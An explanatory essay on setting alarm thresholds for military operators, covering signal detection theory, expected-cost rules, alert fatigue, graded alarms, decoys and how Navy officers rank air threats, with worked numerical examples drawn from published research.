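# Alerting Military Operators to High-Cost Threats Without Overloading Their Attention

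## Alerts, errors and attention when a machine helps find targets

A watchstander at a warship's air-defence console monitors everything the ship's sensors pick up in the air. Suppose the screen shows forty contacts, most of them airliners, friendly aircraft and stray radar returns from birds or waves. A new contact has just appeared, flying low and fast. It may be an anti-ship missile, which would give the crew perhaps a minute to act. The watchstander is answering a radio call and still has to give another station a report on a helicopter. The ship's software has already roughly estimated how likely the new contact is to be hostile. It could sound a horn, flash the contact's symbol, move the contact to the top of a list, or wait for more data.

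Someone has to decide long beforehand how certain the system must be before it sounds a horn. A horn that sounds for anything resembling a missile will go off many times in a watch, nearly always for nothing, and the watchstander may come to ignore it or switch it off, but one that requires near certainty may sound too late. Designers face the same choice when they build alerts for drone operators, tank gunners and air base guards. So do engineers of hospital monitors, power-station control rooms and cars, and much of the vocabulary comes from these civilian fields. They use "alert" to mean a signal by which a machine draws the operator's attention to an event.

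### How much the machine does

Lethal-relevant autonomy is automation that helps find, rank or engage targets, whether or not a person makes the final decision to use force. Aided target recognition (AiTR) software detects possible targets in sensor data and cues the operator by marking them, leaving the operator to decide what to do. Other software ranks contacts by apparent danger, and a busy operator may never look at those near the bottom of the list. The category extends to weapons that fire unless a person stops them. A supervisor who overlooks a notice that such a weapon is about to fire loses the chance to prevent the shot, whereas a watchstander who overlooks a cue may fail to respond to a real threat and let an attack through.

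The US Department of Defense classifies autonomy in weapons by who selects the target. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The weapon may cue the operator to targets and prioritise them, as long as the operator chooses what to engage. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as a subclass of autonomous weapons, designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement.

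A change in policy alone can move the same hardware between these classes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still has to approve each engagement, which puts the person "in the loop". The policy in force would determine whether the same message on the operator's screen was a request for permission or a last warning.

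The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so detection software on an unarmed surveillance drone can fall outside it even when a mark on the screen starts the steps that lead to a strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Secretary of War in June to update the directive within 90 days and have it reviewed every year, but the department does not appear to have published a new text as of early December.

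### Four outcomes and one threshold

A detector that gives a yes-or-no answer about an uncertain event can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | A threat is present | No threat is present |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine gives an alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The machine gives no alert** | Miss | Correct rejection |

A miss in this table is an error by the machine. If the horn sounds and the watchstander overlooks it, that is an operator's miss, which a better radar will not prevent.

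Signal detection theory, the standard account of such detectors, explains why they both miss threats and raise false alarms. In a simple case, the software gives each contact a single score for how much its speed, height and heading resemble a missile's. The scores of harmless contacts form a bell-shaped curve, and the scores of real missiles form another curve further up the scale. The curves overlap because some harmless aircraft fly low and fast towards the ship and some missiles give a faint return. The distance between the curves is the detector's sensitivity, written *d′*, which measures how well it separates threats from harmless contacts (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*). The machine gives an alert when a contact's score reaches the alarm threshold. Wherever the designer sets that threshold within the overlap,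 some missiles will score below it and be missed, and some harmless contacts will score above it and cause false alarms.

Wiczorek and Meyer designed two decision aids for a laboratory task in which half the items were faulty. Each aid had its threshold midway between the curves. The better aid, with a sensitivity of 2.6, was right nine times in ten, and the poorer one, at 1.05, was right seven times in ten. If a designer lowered both thresholds until each aid missed only one faulty item in a hundred, bell curves imply that the better aid would give false alarms on about four in ten of the sound items, and the poorer aid on about nine in ten. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and how many it adds depends on the sensitivity. To reduce both errors together, the designer has to move the curves apart with a sharper sensor, more data or better software. A claim that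 a detector will miss almost nothing therefore means little without its false-alarm rate.

The right threshold depends on how much each outcome is worth. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) assigns a value to each of the four outcomes, and a short formula combines such values with the base rate, the share of all observed events that are real threats, to give the threshold. Practice is often cruder. Wiczorek and Meyer describe a "fail-safe approach" in which designers set thresholds so low that the slightest deviation from normal triggers an alarm, and most alarms are false.

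An early alert leaves more time to prepare, but *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that it also leaves more time for the danger to go away, which makes the alert false. Likewise, if a ship's software alerts on the first faint return, the contact may turn aside a few seconds later.

The operator is also a detector. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* models the person and the machine as having separate sensitivities, and treats the machine's output as one input that the person can combine with other information. Watchstanders may know, for example, that an airliner is due on the bearing of an alert, or that the radar behaves oddly near the coast. Their own judgment can compensate for a mediocre alert if they have the time and attention to form it.

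### Attention and the cost of interrupting it

Watchstanders have too little attention to watch everything. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) observes that operators in industrial control rooms can monitor only some of their indicators at any moment. An alarm exists to shift their attention to something they have not noticed. Its salience is how strongly it does this, and a designer can raise it through sound, colour, motion, touch or position. Peripheral vision quickly registers light and movement, and hearing works in every direction. A sound therefore interrupts operators wherever they are looking, and they then search for the flashing light that marks the location.

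A horn draws an operator's attention just as well for a trivial event as for a serious one. With each interruption, the operator spends seconds looking and puts down other work, which may itself concern a threat. When tasks compete for the same mental resources, workload rises and responses get worse, so an alert can harm the handling of something more urgent.

An alert's salience also depends on what else is on the display. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, ask that signals be identifiable, meaning that they stand out from the background, and distinguishable, meaning that the user can tell them apart. Signals can mask each other. A flashing red symbol that is conspicuous on a calm screen is nearly invisible among thirty others like it, so nobody can judge an alert's salience by testing it alone on a quiet console.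 Jalaeian and colleagues suggest spreading signals over different senses and giving a high-priority message a unique sound.

A false alarm is an alert given when there is no threat, while an unwanted alert is accurate but not worth the interruption. Herdt and colleagues make the same distinction, but call the second kind a nuisance alarm and judge it by the information's value to the operator. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a marathon runner in hospital, whose resting heart rate can be low enough to keep setting off the alarm. The reading is correct, but the patient is fine. At the air-defence console, an unwanted alert might concern a hostile patrol aircraft that the watchstander has been following for twenty minutes, or a contact that repeatedly crosses the edge of a warning zone and sets off the horn each time.

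False alarms and unwanted alerts need different remedies. A more sensitive detector gives fewer false alarms, but it will still report the familiar patrol aircraft. Reducing unwanted alerts requires some estimate of what the operator already knows and is busy with. In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2011) built software around this idea for people supervising teams that included ground and air robots. They define the value of an alert as, roughly, the benefit of drawing the operator's attention to a piece of information now, minus the disruption caused by interrupting them. An analyst can count false alarms by comparing the machine's log with what was really there, but counting unwanted alerts requires someone to judge their worth, and Wilkins and colleagues gave that job to subject-matter experts.

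### How operators respond, and the two ways to fail

Researchers use the term compliance for acting on a machine's alert, and reliance for taking no precaution when the machine gives no alert. A watchstander complies by turning to the flagged contact when the horn sounds, and relies on the machine by catching up on the log while the horn is silent. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, favour these terms because they name behaviour that an observer can record. Trust is a state of mind that an observer has to infer, and people may report that they trust a machine but then do the job by hand.

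Wiczorek and Meyer measure compliance and reliance by treating the person as a detector with their own threshold for acting. Compliance is how far that threshold drops when the machine signals a problem, so the person acts on weaker evidence. Reliance is how far it rises when the machine signals that all is well.

Operators can comply with alerts or rely on the machine too much. An operator who accepts every alert without checking is over-complying, which at an air-defence console could lead to a missile being fired at an airliner. An operator who habitually doesn't look because no alert has sounded is over-relying. When the machine often misses targets, operators learn to watch the raw display themselves, which lowers reliance. Frequent false alarms lower compliance, and Drnec and colleagues note that operators then spend scarce time and attention verifying each alert before they choose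 a response.

The cry-wolf effect is the slower or rarer response to alerts that follows many false alarms. If nineteen of the last twenty alerts were false, a busy operator may reasonably finish a radio call before checking the next one, but that delay is dangerous if the alert is for a real missile. The effect also varies. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that studies of collision warnings in cars disagree on how much false alarms reduce compliance.

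An alerting system can fail by over-alerting, when it interrupts too often or too loudly for what it has to report, or by under-alerting, when a real threat gets no signal or one too faint to notice. A designer who fears under-alerting will lower the threshold and turn up the volume, but this can lead to under-alerting if the operator responds by switching the alarm off. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* cites a trawler that flooded off the coast of Scotland in April 2016. The boat had a flood alarm, but the crew had deactivated it because false alarms kept waking them, and three fishermen drowned. The 1987 missile attack on the American frigate USS Stark also involved a silenced alarm.

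Instead of switching an alarm off, operators can turn down its volume or raise its threshold, but these changes carry some of the same risk. Herdt and colleagues report that letting operators change alarm settings adds work and sometimes increases the number of missed events. Whoever takes the next watch may not know that the settings have changed, since the console is quiet both when there is no threat and when the alarm is disabled. This is a practical reason for the Department of Defense directive's requirement that the interface of the weapons it covers provide "transparent feedback on system status".

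Several kinds of evidence bear on how to alert operators to threats without overloading their attention. Decision theory derives an alert threshold from how harmful misses and false alarms are and how often threats occur. Studies of expert judgement record which contacts experienced officers would attend to first, and why. In one system evaluation, experts graded the alerts that software produced during a simulated Army operation. Laboratory experiments vary the rates of false alarms and misses and measure how people respond, while display experiments test whether highlighting some contacts and dimming others helps operators or hides things they need to see. Accident investigations reconstruct attacks that got through and cases in which crews mistook friendly or civilian aircraft for threats and shot them down. Operational tests and reports from units describe how whole systems work when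 soldiers and sailors use them.

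## How the cost of a miss sets the alarm threshold

In decision theory, a designer sets an alarm threshold by weighing the effort wasted on false alarms against the damage caused by misses. The best threshold minimizes the sum of these two losses, each weighted by how often it occurs. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the formula to a 1954 paper on signal detection by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, and applies it to HIV blood tests and the search for cracks in aircraft wings.

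### The expected-cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a contact is a threat, given everything the sensors have picked up. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. An alert is wasted only if the contact is harmless, so on average it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FA. Silence costs *p* × C_miss. The alert is cheaper when *p* × C_miss is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

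*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the machine should alert the operator whenever the probability of a threat is above 1 in 1,001. If the two errors are equally bad, it should do so only when a threat is more likely than not.

Many detectors produce a score instead of a probability, so designers also need the rule in another form. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more often a threat would produce it than a harmless contact would. On the two bell curves, it is the height of the threat curve at that score divided by the height of the harmless curve. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a contact is a threat as the odds before any evidence, set by the base rate, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The machine should therefore give an alert when:

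likelihood ratio > [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [C_FA / C_miss]

The threshold rises when threats are rare, because the first bracket is large, and falls when misses are very harmful, because the second bracket is small.

Swets and his co-authors also count the benefits of being right, adding the benefit of a correct rejection to C_FA and the benefit of a hit to C_miss. C_miss then measures how much difference an alert could make. If a missile will arrive in five seconds and the crew has no defence that works that quickly, C_miss is zero even if many people die, because an alert would save nobody.

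C_FA also depends on what the alert triggers. A false alarm that flashes a symbol draws a glance, one that sounds a horn interrupts everyone in the room, and one that leads a crew to fire a missile at an airliner may kill hundreds of people. Evidence that easily justifies sounding a horn can therefore be far too weak to justify firing a missile.

### A worked example with 2,000 contacts

In this invented example, a ship's software tracks 2,000 contacts in a watch, and 2 of them are threats. A miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. The detector's *d′* is 2, so threats score on average 2 standard deviations above harmless contacts, whose average score is 0.

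The base rate is 1 in 1,000, so the first bracket is 999. The second is 1/1,000. Their product is 0.999, because the rarity of threats and the cost of missing them almost cancel out. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 0.999 at the midpoint between the curves, a score of 1, so the threshold is set there. About 84% of threats score above it, but so do 16% of the 1,998 harmless contacts, such as aircraft and seabirds. The machine therefore gives about 319 alerts in a four-hour watch, or one every 45 seconds, and about 1 in 190 is real.

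| Threshold | Alerts per watch | Threats caught by the machine | Share of alerts that are real | Expected cost (one false alarm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on everything | 2,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,998 |
| Midpoint (1.0) | 319 | 84% | 1 in 190 | 634 |
| Strict (2.33) | about 20 | 37% | 1 in 28 | 1,278 |
| Never alert | 0 | 0% | – | 2,000 |

With these costs, the strict threshold has twice the total cost of the midpoint, though most operators would probably prefer it. It spares the crew about 300 false alarms but lets through roughly one more missile per watch. Alerting on everything catches every threat but is about as bad as having no alarm. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) likewise argues that without a limit or a cost on false alarms, the best automated checker would reject everything.

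Designers sometimes use only half of the formula. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues describe several such shortcuts in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*. One maximises the share of correct decisions and ignores the costs. In the example, it would raise the threshold to about 4.5, where the alarm classifies about 99.9% of contacts correctly but catches fewer than one threat in a hundred. Another, Laplace's rule, ignores the base rate and treats threats and harmless contacts as equally common. It would give an alert on 99% of contacts. The "fail-safe approach" that Wiczorek and Meyer describe comes close to this second mistake.

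### Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

The odds in the example are poor mainly because the base rate of threats is low. With 999 harmless contacts for each threat, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are threats. Swets and colleagues give an extreme case, a plastic-explosives detector that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for screening luggage. It would have caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags. By one estimate, it would have produced 5 million false alarms for each real bomb, which implies about one bomb in 100 million bags.

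Cockpit warnings have the same problem. Officials asked whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one alarm in 20 was true, and the FAA once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Yet according to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers complied. A navy that wrote its contract this way could get a system that performs like the first row of the table.

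A better detector helps, but the improvement has to be large. The sensitivity of the machine in the example would have to rise from 2 to about 4.1 for half of its alerts to be real while it still caught 84% of threats.

### Adding the operator

The costs in the table assume that the crew acts on every alert, as it should on the designer's own figures. Botzer and colleagues show that the expected-cost rule also applies to the person receiving the alert: acting has the lower expected cost when the share of alerts that are real exceeds C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss). Here that share is 1 in 190, well above the threshold of 1 in 1,001.

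But a watchstander who took 30 seconds to check each of 319 alerts would spend two hours and 40 minutes of a four-hour watch on them. The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but the three-hundredth in a watch does more harm than the first, because attention is limited and by then each check displaces work that matters.

Suppose the crew acts on 90% of the rare alerts from the strict threshold. The machine detects 37% of threats, so the crew responds to 33% of them. With the threshold at the midpoint, the machine detects 84%, and the share the crew responds to is 84% multiplied by its compliance. The midpoint threshold therefore matches the strict one when compliance with its more frequent alerts is about 40%. Below that, the crew responds to fewer threats even though the machine detects more than twice as many. If the designer also counts the full penalty for every false alarm,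 the midpoint threshold needs compliance of about 57% to do better. Laboratory experiments can measure how far compliance actually falls as false alarms increase.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this problem for factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. They modelled the alarm and the operator as two detectors in sequence. The alarm sounds when a noisy signal crosses a threshold, and the operator then examines further data to confirm or reject the alarm. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm alone the best balance of hits and false alarms, but in the model this threshold did not give the best performance for the alarm and operator together. Their joint performance depended heavily on how the operator's way of monitoring interacted with the threshold, and designers could improve it greatly by setting the threshold to suit the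 operator's workload.

The model also allows the two detectors' errors to be partly correlated. A watchstander who checks an alert against the same radar picture that caused the software's error is likely to make the same error.

Human review also loses some true alerts. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) modelled analysts who review alerts from an intrusion detector. When they could review only 12% of the alert volume, 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events led to action. When they reviewed every alert, only 0.7% of harmless events led to action, but so did fewer attacks (88.5%), because the analysts were only 90% accurate. These figures come from a model, and real analysts would probably become less accurate as the queue grew. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) models this effect by making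 the operator's judgment depend on the number of cases the machine refers.

A designer can also start from how much checking people can do. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds. The machine classifies cases above the upper one and below the lower one, and a person reviews those in between. For each limit on how many cases people review, the designer searches for the pair of thresholds that gives the most accurate result. In one simulation with people reviewing at most 20% of cases, the best pair scored about 0.93 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases caught with the share of positive verdicts that are right. F1 suits air defence poorly because it weights the two shares equally, and the paper notes that catching real cases matters more in threat detection.

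An alarm may not improve an operator's performance. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, read Sorkin and Woods's analysis as showing that a person with an alarm does better than a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. When threats are rare, that condition is harder to meet. Wiczorek and Meyer add that in many experiments, people with an alarm distinguished threats from non-threats less accurately than the alarm alone.

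### Graded alarms

A yes-or-no alarm discards most of what the software has calculated. In the example, the same horn sounds for a contact that scores just above 1, which has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a threat, and for one that scores 4, which has nearly a 3-in-10 chance.

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has two or more thresholds and gives a different signal when a score passes each one. The software might mark a contact amber if it scores between 1 and 2.33 and red if it scores higher. The ship still gets 319 alerts. About 20 are red, and 1 in 28 of these is real. The other 298 or so are amber, and about 1 in 317 is real. The watchstander can stop other work for a red alert and glance at amber ones when there is time.

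If the crew acts on 90% of red alerts and 40% of amber ones, it responds to 52% of the threats. With the single frequent alarm and 40% compliance, it responds to 34%. The machine detects the same contacts in both cases, so the whole gain comes from directing the crew's limited effort to the contacts more likely to be threats.

The gain depends on people continuing to respond to red while hearing many amber signals. It also depends on their responding to amber, because the amber band holds so many more contacts that it includes 56% of the threats the machine detects. A crew that learns to ignore amber will miss those threats and do no better than it would have with the strict threshold alone, which produces 298 fewer signals.

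Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested such displays on people doing a tracking task and reported that the displays could improve how people divided their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load. In principle, a designer can use the expected-cost rule to place each boundary, comparing the extra cost of the stronger response with the extra protection it gives.

### Subtracting the cost of interruption

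So far C_FA has been fixed, but the cost of an interruption depends on what it interrupts. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), at Microsoft Research, built a theory of alerts around this fact in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*. They applied it to email, but the method is general.

They start with the expected criticality of a message, meaning the average loss for each minute that the user goes without reading it. The software doesn't know how urgent a message is, so it estimates the probability of each level of urgency and averages the losses. It then estimates when the user would have looked anyway. An alert only saves the time between now and then, so its expected value is:

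value of alerting now = expected criticality × time until the user would have looked

Finally, the software subtracts the expected cost of the interruption, averaged over what the user may be doing. If the result is positive, it sends the alert. Wilkins and colleagues later defined the value of an alert in the same form.

Suppose a contact on the air-defence console has a 1-in-10 chance of being hostile, and each second of delay costs 10 units if it is. The expected criticality is then 1 unit per second. If the watchstander would otherwise look at that part of the screen in 20 seconds, an alert is worth 20 units. That justifies interrupting a log entry, at a cost of 5 units, but not the handling of another missile, at a cost of 50. If the watchstander would look within 3 seconds anyway, the alert is worth at most 3 units, so even the log entry should not be interrupted. An alert about a patrol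 aircraft that the watchstander is already following saves no time and so has no value. The theory therefore screens out unwanted alerts as well as false ones.

Horvitz and colleagues also consider grouping several messages into one alert, which gives the user their combined value for a single, somewhat more complicated interruption. The researchers warn that adding up the values exaggerates the benefit when the messages concern the same thing. A salvo of twelve missiles on one bearing is an obvious candidate for a single alert.

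Two parts of the method transfer badly to combat. The simple version assumes that each minute of delay adds the same loss, whereas the loss from ignoring a missile may be small for half a minute and become total a few seconds later. The method allows for losses that change over time, but someone then has to specify how they change. The software must also estimate what the user is attending to. For office workers, the Microsoft team proposed inferring this from calendars, the sound in the room, and mouse and keyboard activity. If a ship's software wrongly classified a watchstander as too busy to interrupt, it would hold back a true alert, with the same effect as a miss.

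### Costs and base rates that nobody knows

The formula needs a number for how bad a miss is, and a miss at sea may kill two hundred people. Few officials will commit to such a number. Swets and colleagues ask how many harmless patients a hospital should detain to avoid releasing one who turns violent, and observe that "No court has ever answered that question with a number." They argue that any threshold implies a number, even when officials refuse to state one. In the example, a designer who chose the strict threshold of 2.33 because 20 alerts a watch felt reasonable would be acting as though a miss were only about 70 times as bad as a false alarm. Stating the number invites criticism, which Swets and colleagues consider an advantage because it lets critics correct a judgment they could not dispute if it stayed an intuition.

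The cost assigned to a miss doesn't have to be exact. If the true ratio in the example is 1,000 and the designer uses 500 or 2,000, the expected cost rises by about 9%. A tenfold error in either direction raises it by about 80%. So it's worth agreeing on the rough order of magnitude, but not arguing about the second digit. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) similarly argues that evaluators who can't agree on one threshold should score a detector over the range of thresholds that users might plausibly choose.

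Another method, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach, is to fix the number of false alarms that people can tolerate and catch as many threats as possible within that limit. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) applies it to a driving aid that listens for hazards out of sight, and converts the false-alarm rate into alarms per hour. Even a rate of 1% came to 58 false alarms per hour of safe driving, and 5% came to 262. These estimates rest on only about six minutes of hazard-free sound, so a single extra alarm would change them by nearly ten an hour. Alarms per hour is still the right unit to show a crew. Setting a limit still involves putting a value on a life, though. A limit of 20 false alarms a watch gives the strict threshold again, and with it the ratio of 70 to 1.

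Base rates are harder still, because they change. If war breaks out and the ship meets 20 threats among its 2,000 contacts, the formula, with the same costs, moves the threshold from 1 to about −0.2. The machine would then catch 98% of threats but give more than 1,100 alerts a watch, which no crew could check. In peacetime the formula produces too few alerts. If a ship meets one real threat in a thousand watches, a cost ratio of 1,000 sets the threshold so high that the machine would catch only about one threat in 400. To keep the threshold at the midpoint, the designer would have to treat a miss as about 2 million times as bad as a false alarm.

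Someone therefore has to move the threshold when the situation changes, and people do this badly. In the first of two experiments by Botzer and colleagues, 72 engineering students set the threshold for a machine that detected faulty products. They knew the fault rate and the payoffs, and could adjust the threshold after every ten products. None of the groups reached the best setting, although those who learned what share of the machine's verdicts would be right came closest. Botzer and colleagues also cite a common finding called "sluggish beta", in which people move their thresholds in the direction the formula requires, but not far enough. In an earlier study they describe, people adjusted the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. A crew going from peace to war in an afternoon would have less information than these students had.

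The cost of a miss also varies by threat. If missing an anti-ship missile is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and missing a surveillance drone is 10 times as bad, the machine should report a possible missile at a probability of 0.1% but a possible drone only at about 9%. It can apply separate thresholds only if it can tell roughly what kind of contact it has. A deeper limit, which Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, is that the standard theory classes every state of the world as either signal or noise. A hostile aircraft that has shadowed the ship for an hour without opening fire doesn't fit well into either class.

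### Decoys and an enemy who adapts

Unlike birds and airliners, an enemy studies the alarm and can choose how many false alarms the crew hears. The techniques in the U.S. Army's deception manual, *FM 3-13.4* (2019), include overloading enemy sensors with false indicators and repeating a pattern until the enemy stops reacting to it. Its historical example is the escape of three German warships from Brest on 12 February 1942. The Germans had jammed British radars at the same time every day until the operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere, and the operators dismissed the jamming again on the day of the escape.

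The Army's older manual, *FM 90-2*, describes a British operation that exploited the opposite weakness. For some time, British Mosquito bombers had flown the same route to raid Berlin, and German fighters had gone up to meet them. On 17 August 1943, eight Mosquitoes flew the route again and drew 203 fighters to Berlin while 597 bombers attacked Peenemünde. The diversion relied on the defenders responding to the warning as they should have.

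The same manual cites a 1981 CIA study of historical deceptions. Attackers achieved surprise in 92% of cases when they combined false alerts with other kinds of deception, and in 67% when they used only the other kinds. The false alerts may not explain the whole difference. Attackers with the time and resources to stage them may have been better prepared in other ways, and successful surprises are more likely to be recorded.

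Decoys weaken the main remedy for false alarms, which is to raise the threshold. Suppose an enemy sends 200 decoys along with the 2 missiles in the worked example, and the sensor cannot tell them apart. At the strict threshold, alerts rise from about 20 to about 95, and the share that are real drops from 1 in 28 to 1 in 128. Raising the threshold further removes decoys and missiles in equal proportion, so the share can never exceed 1 in 101. The only solutions are a sensor that can distinguish decoys from missiles or a commander who has the resources to treat every decoy as a missile.

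The base rate of attacks can also change when an enemy watches how the defence responds. *Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compared two ways of setting a fraud detector. Decision theory takes the rate of fraud as given, while game theory assumes that fraudsters change their behaviour in response to the detector. Under most conditions firms lost less money with the game-theory settings, because decision theory frequently made the detector too strict or too lax. But game theory requires estimates of what the fraudsters stand to gain and lose, which are hard to obtain. It is probably even harder to estimate how much an enemy values its own drones and missiles. Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, dispute that strategic opponents call for game theory instead of decision theory. With either method,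 the designer has to consider what the enemy will do once it learns where the threshold is.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) studies a defence for operators of industrial control systems. In its scenario, an attacker sets off a flood of alerts, for instance with repeated failed logins, while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The software learns which categories of alert to make less noticeable, so that the operator has time to finish inspecting the others. In simulations with modelled operators, it cut the risk from such attacks by up to 20%, a modest gain. The method would carry a further danger on a warship, because an enemy who found out which category the software was making less noticeable would try to make its missiles look like that category.

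## How experts rank threats

The expected-cost rule needs a figure for how bad it would be to miss each kind of threat. Historical records seldom provide one, because attacks on warships are rare and navies keep many of the details secret. Designers therefore ask subject-matter experts, in this case officers who have stood the watch, which events matter most, and turn their answers into a ranking. The ranking determines which contacts go to the top of the watchstander's list and which set off the horn.

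*Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control* (Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, 1994) describes a US Navy prototype that used such a ranking. Commanders could have more than 100 aircraft on the screen at once, and they had to select an aircraft and look through a block of text to read its altitude. An anti-ship missile might appear only seconds before impact. The prototype ranked every track (a contact that the sensors are following) by threat, so that officers knew which to examine next. It also gave alerts under conditions that users specified.

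### From a list of events to a form of alert

A ranking starts with a list of events that the sensors can report, such as "contact below 100 feet, faster than 400 knots and closing." That wording also makes it clear that a friendly jet on a training run will match. "Enemy missile" is a poor entry because no radar reports one.

The designer then asks the experts which cues would convince them that each event was a real attack, and what would happen if the crew learned of it late. Interviewers get better answers by taking officers through a realistic scenario and noting what they look up, in what order and why, because officers tend to recite doctrine when questioned in the abstract. Psychologists call this method cognitive task analysis.

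Designers turn the experts' answers into scores. In the simplest scheme, the software multiplies a contact's value on each cue by that cue's weight and adds the results. Experts can also rank whole events or compare them two at a time. When they disagree, the designer can take the average or the median, or use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. It's worth finding out why they disagree before averaging, because an officer from an aircraft carrier and one from a minehunter may both be right about their own ships.

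Next, the designer assigns each level a form of alert. An invented set for the air-defence console might look like this:

| Event | Harm if the crew learns late | Time left to act | Form of alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, fast contact closing on the ship | Loss of the ship | Under a minute | Horn and flashing red symbol |
| Armed aircraft turns towards the ship at 60 miles | Loss of the ship | About eight minutes | Single tone and amber symbol |
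| Surveillance drone comes into view | Enemy learns the ship's position | Several minutes | Entry near the top of the list |
| Airliner drifts out of its air lane | Usually none | Not applicable | Entry in the log |

Finally, the designer runs the system on recorded or simulated watches, both quiet ones and ones with raids, and counts how often each form of alert occurs. Testing with simulated crews can make the ranking look better than it is. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* describes simulations whose builders drew on Navy research into how officers classify aircraft, so a ranking taken from the same research would naturally fit them. Experts can also grade the alerts of a working system, as they did for Wilkins and colleagues.

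### What Navy officers look at

*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises a series of US Navy studies from around 2000, which give the most detailed public account of how air-defence officers judge aircraft. The Navy had begun building decision aids after the crew of USS Stark failed to recognise a real attack and the crew of USS Vincennes mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat. One early aid ranked aircraft automatically, but experienced personnel found the ranking too simple, so the researchers studied how people assessed threats themselves.

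The participants had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles on ships with the Aegis combat system. The researchers found 18 cues in use, although a participant typically used only 6 to 13 of them to assess an aircraft. They weighted each cue by how often participants used it and how early. Six stood out, in this order:

1. the country the aircraft probably came from
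2. its reply to the ship's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal
3. intelligence reports
4. altitude
5. closeness to a commercial air lane
6. its radar emissions

Liebhaber and Feher give the order of the six cues but not their numerical weights. Such weights would also measure how much attention officers give a cue, not how much danger it indicates. An officer may check the IFF reply early because it takes a second to read. That is a good reason to put the reply near the top of a display, but a poor reason to give it the most weight in a threat score.

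Participants first guessed what kind of aircraft they were looking at, such as an airliner or a tactical jet. The guess gave them a starting threat rating and a set of expectations, which the researchers call a template. They then checked the cues against this template rather than simply adding up the evidence. An aircraft that behaved as expected got a lower rating, and a surprise on just one of the top six cues was often enough to change the rating. The number of cues participants examined was unrelated to the rating they gave.

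The experts did not drop their template when they saw unexpected data. In about 36% of such cases, they explained the data in a way that fit their first guess. This is often sensible, since airliners do stray and instruments do fail, but a crew could also convince itself that an attacker is an airliner, or the reverse.

The researchers turned these findings into an algorithm that rates each aircraft from 1 to 7. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. The underlying model checks the six main cues first and stops there if all of them match the template. That saves effort, but an attacker that imitated an airliner on those six cues would not be checked further.

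Liebhaber and Feher tested the algorithm by comparing its ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was 0.708 (p = 0.022). If they used the usual two-sided test, these figures imply only about ten data points, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.93. They also report that the algorithm fell within the range of variation among the human experts, but they don't say how wide that range was or give a separate figure for how far the experts agreed with one another. The more the experts disagreed, the easier it was for the algorithm to fall within their range.

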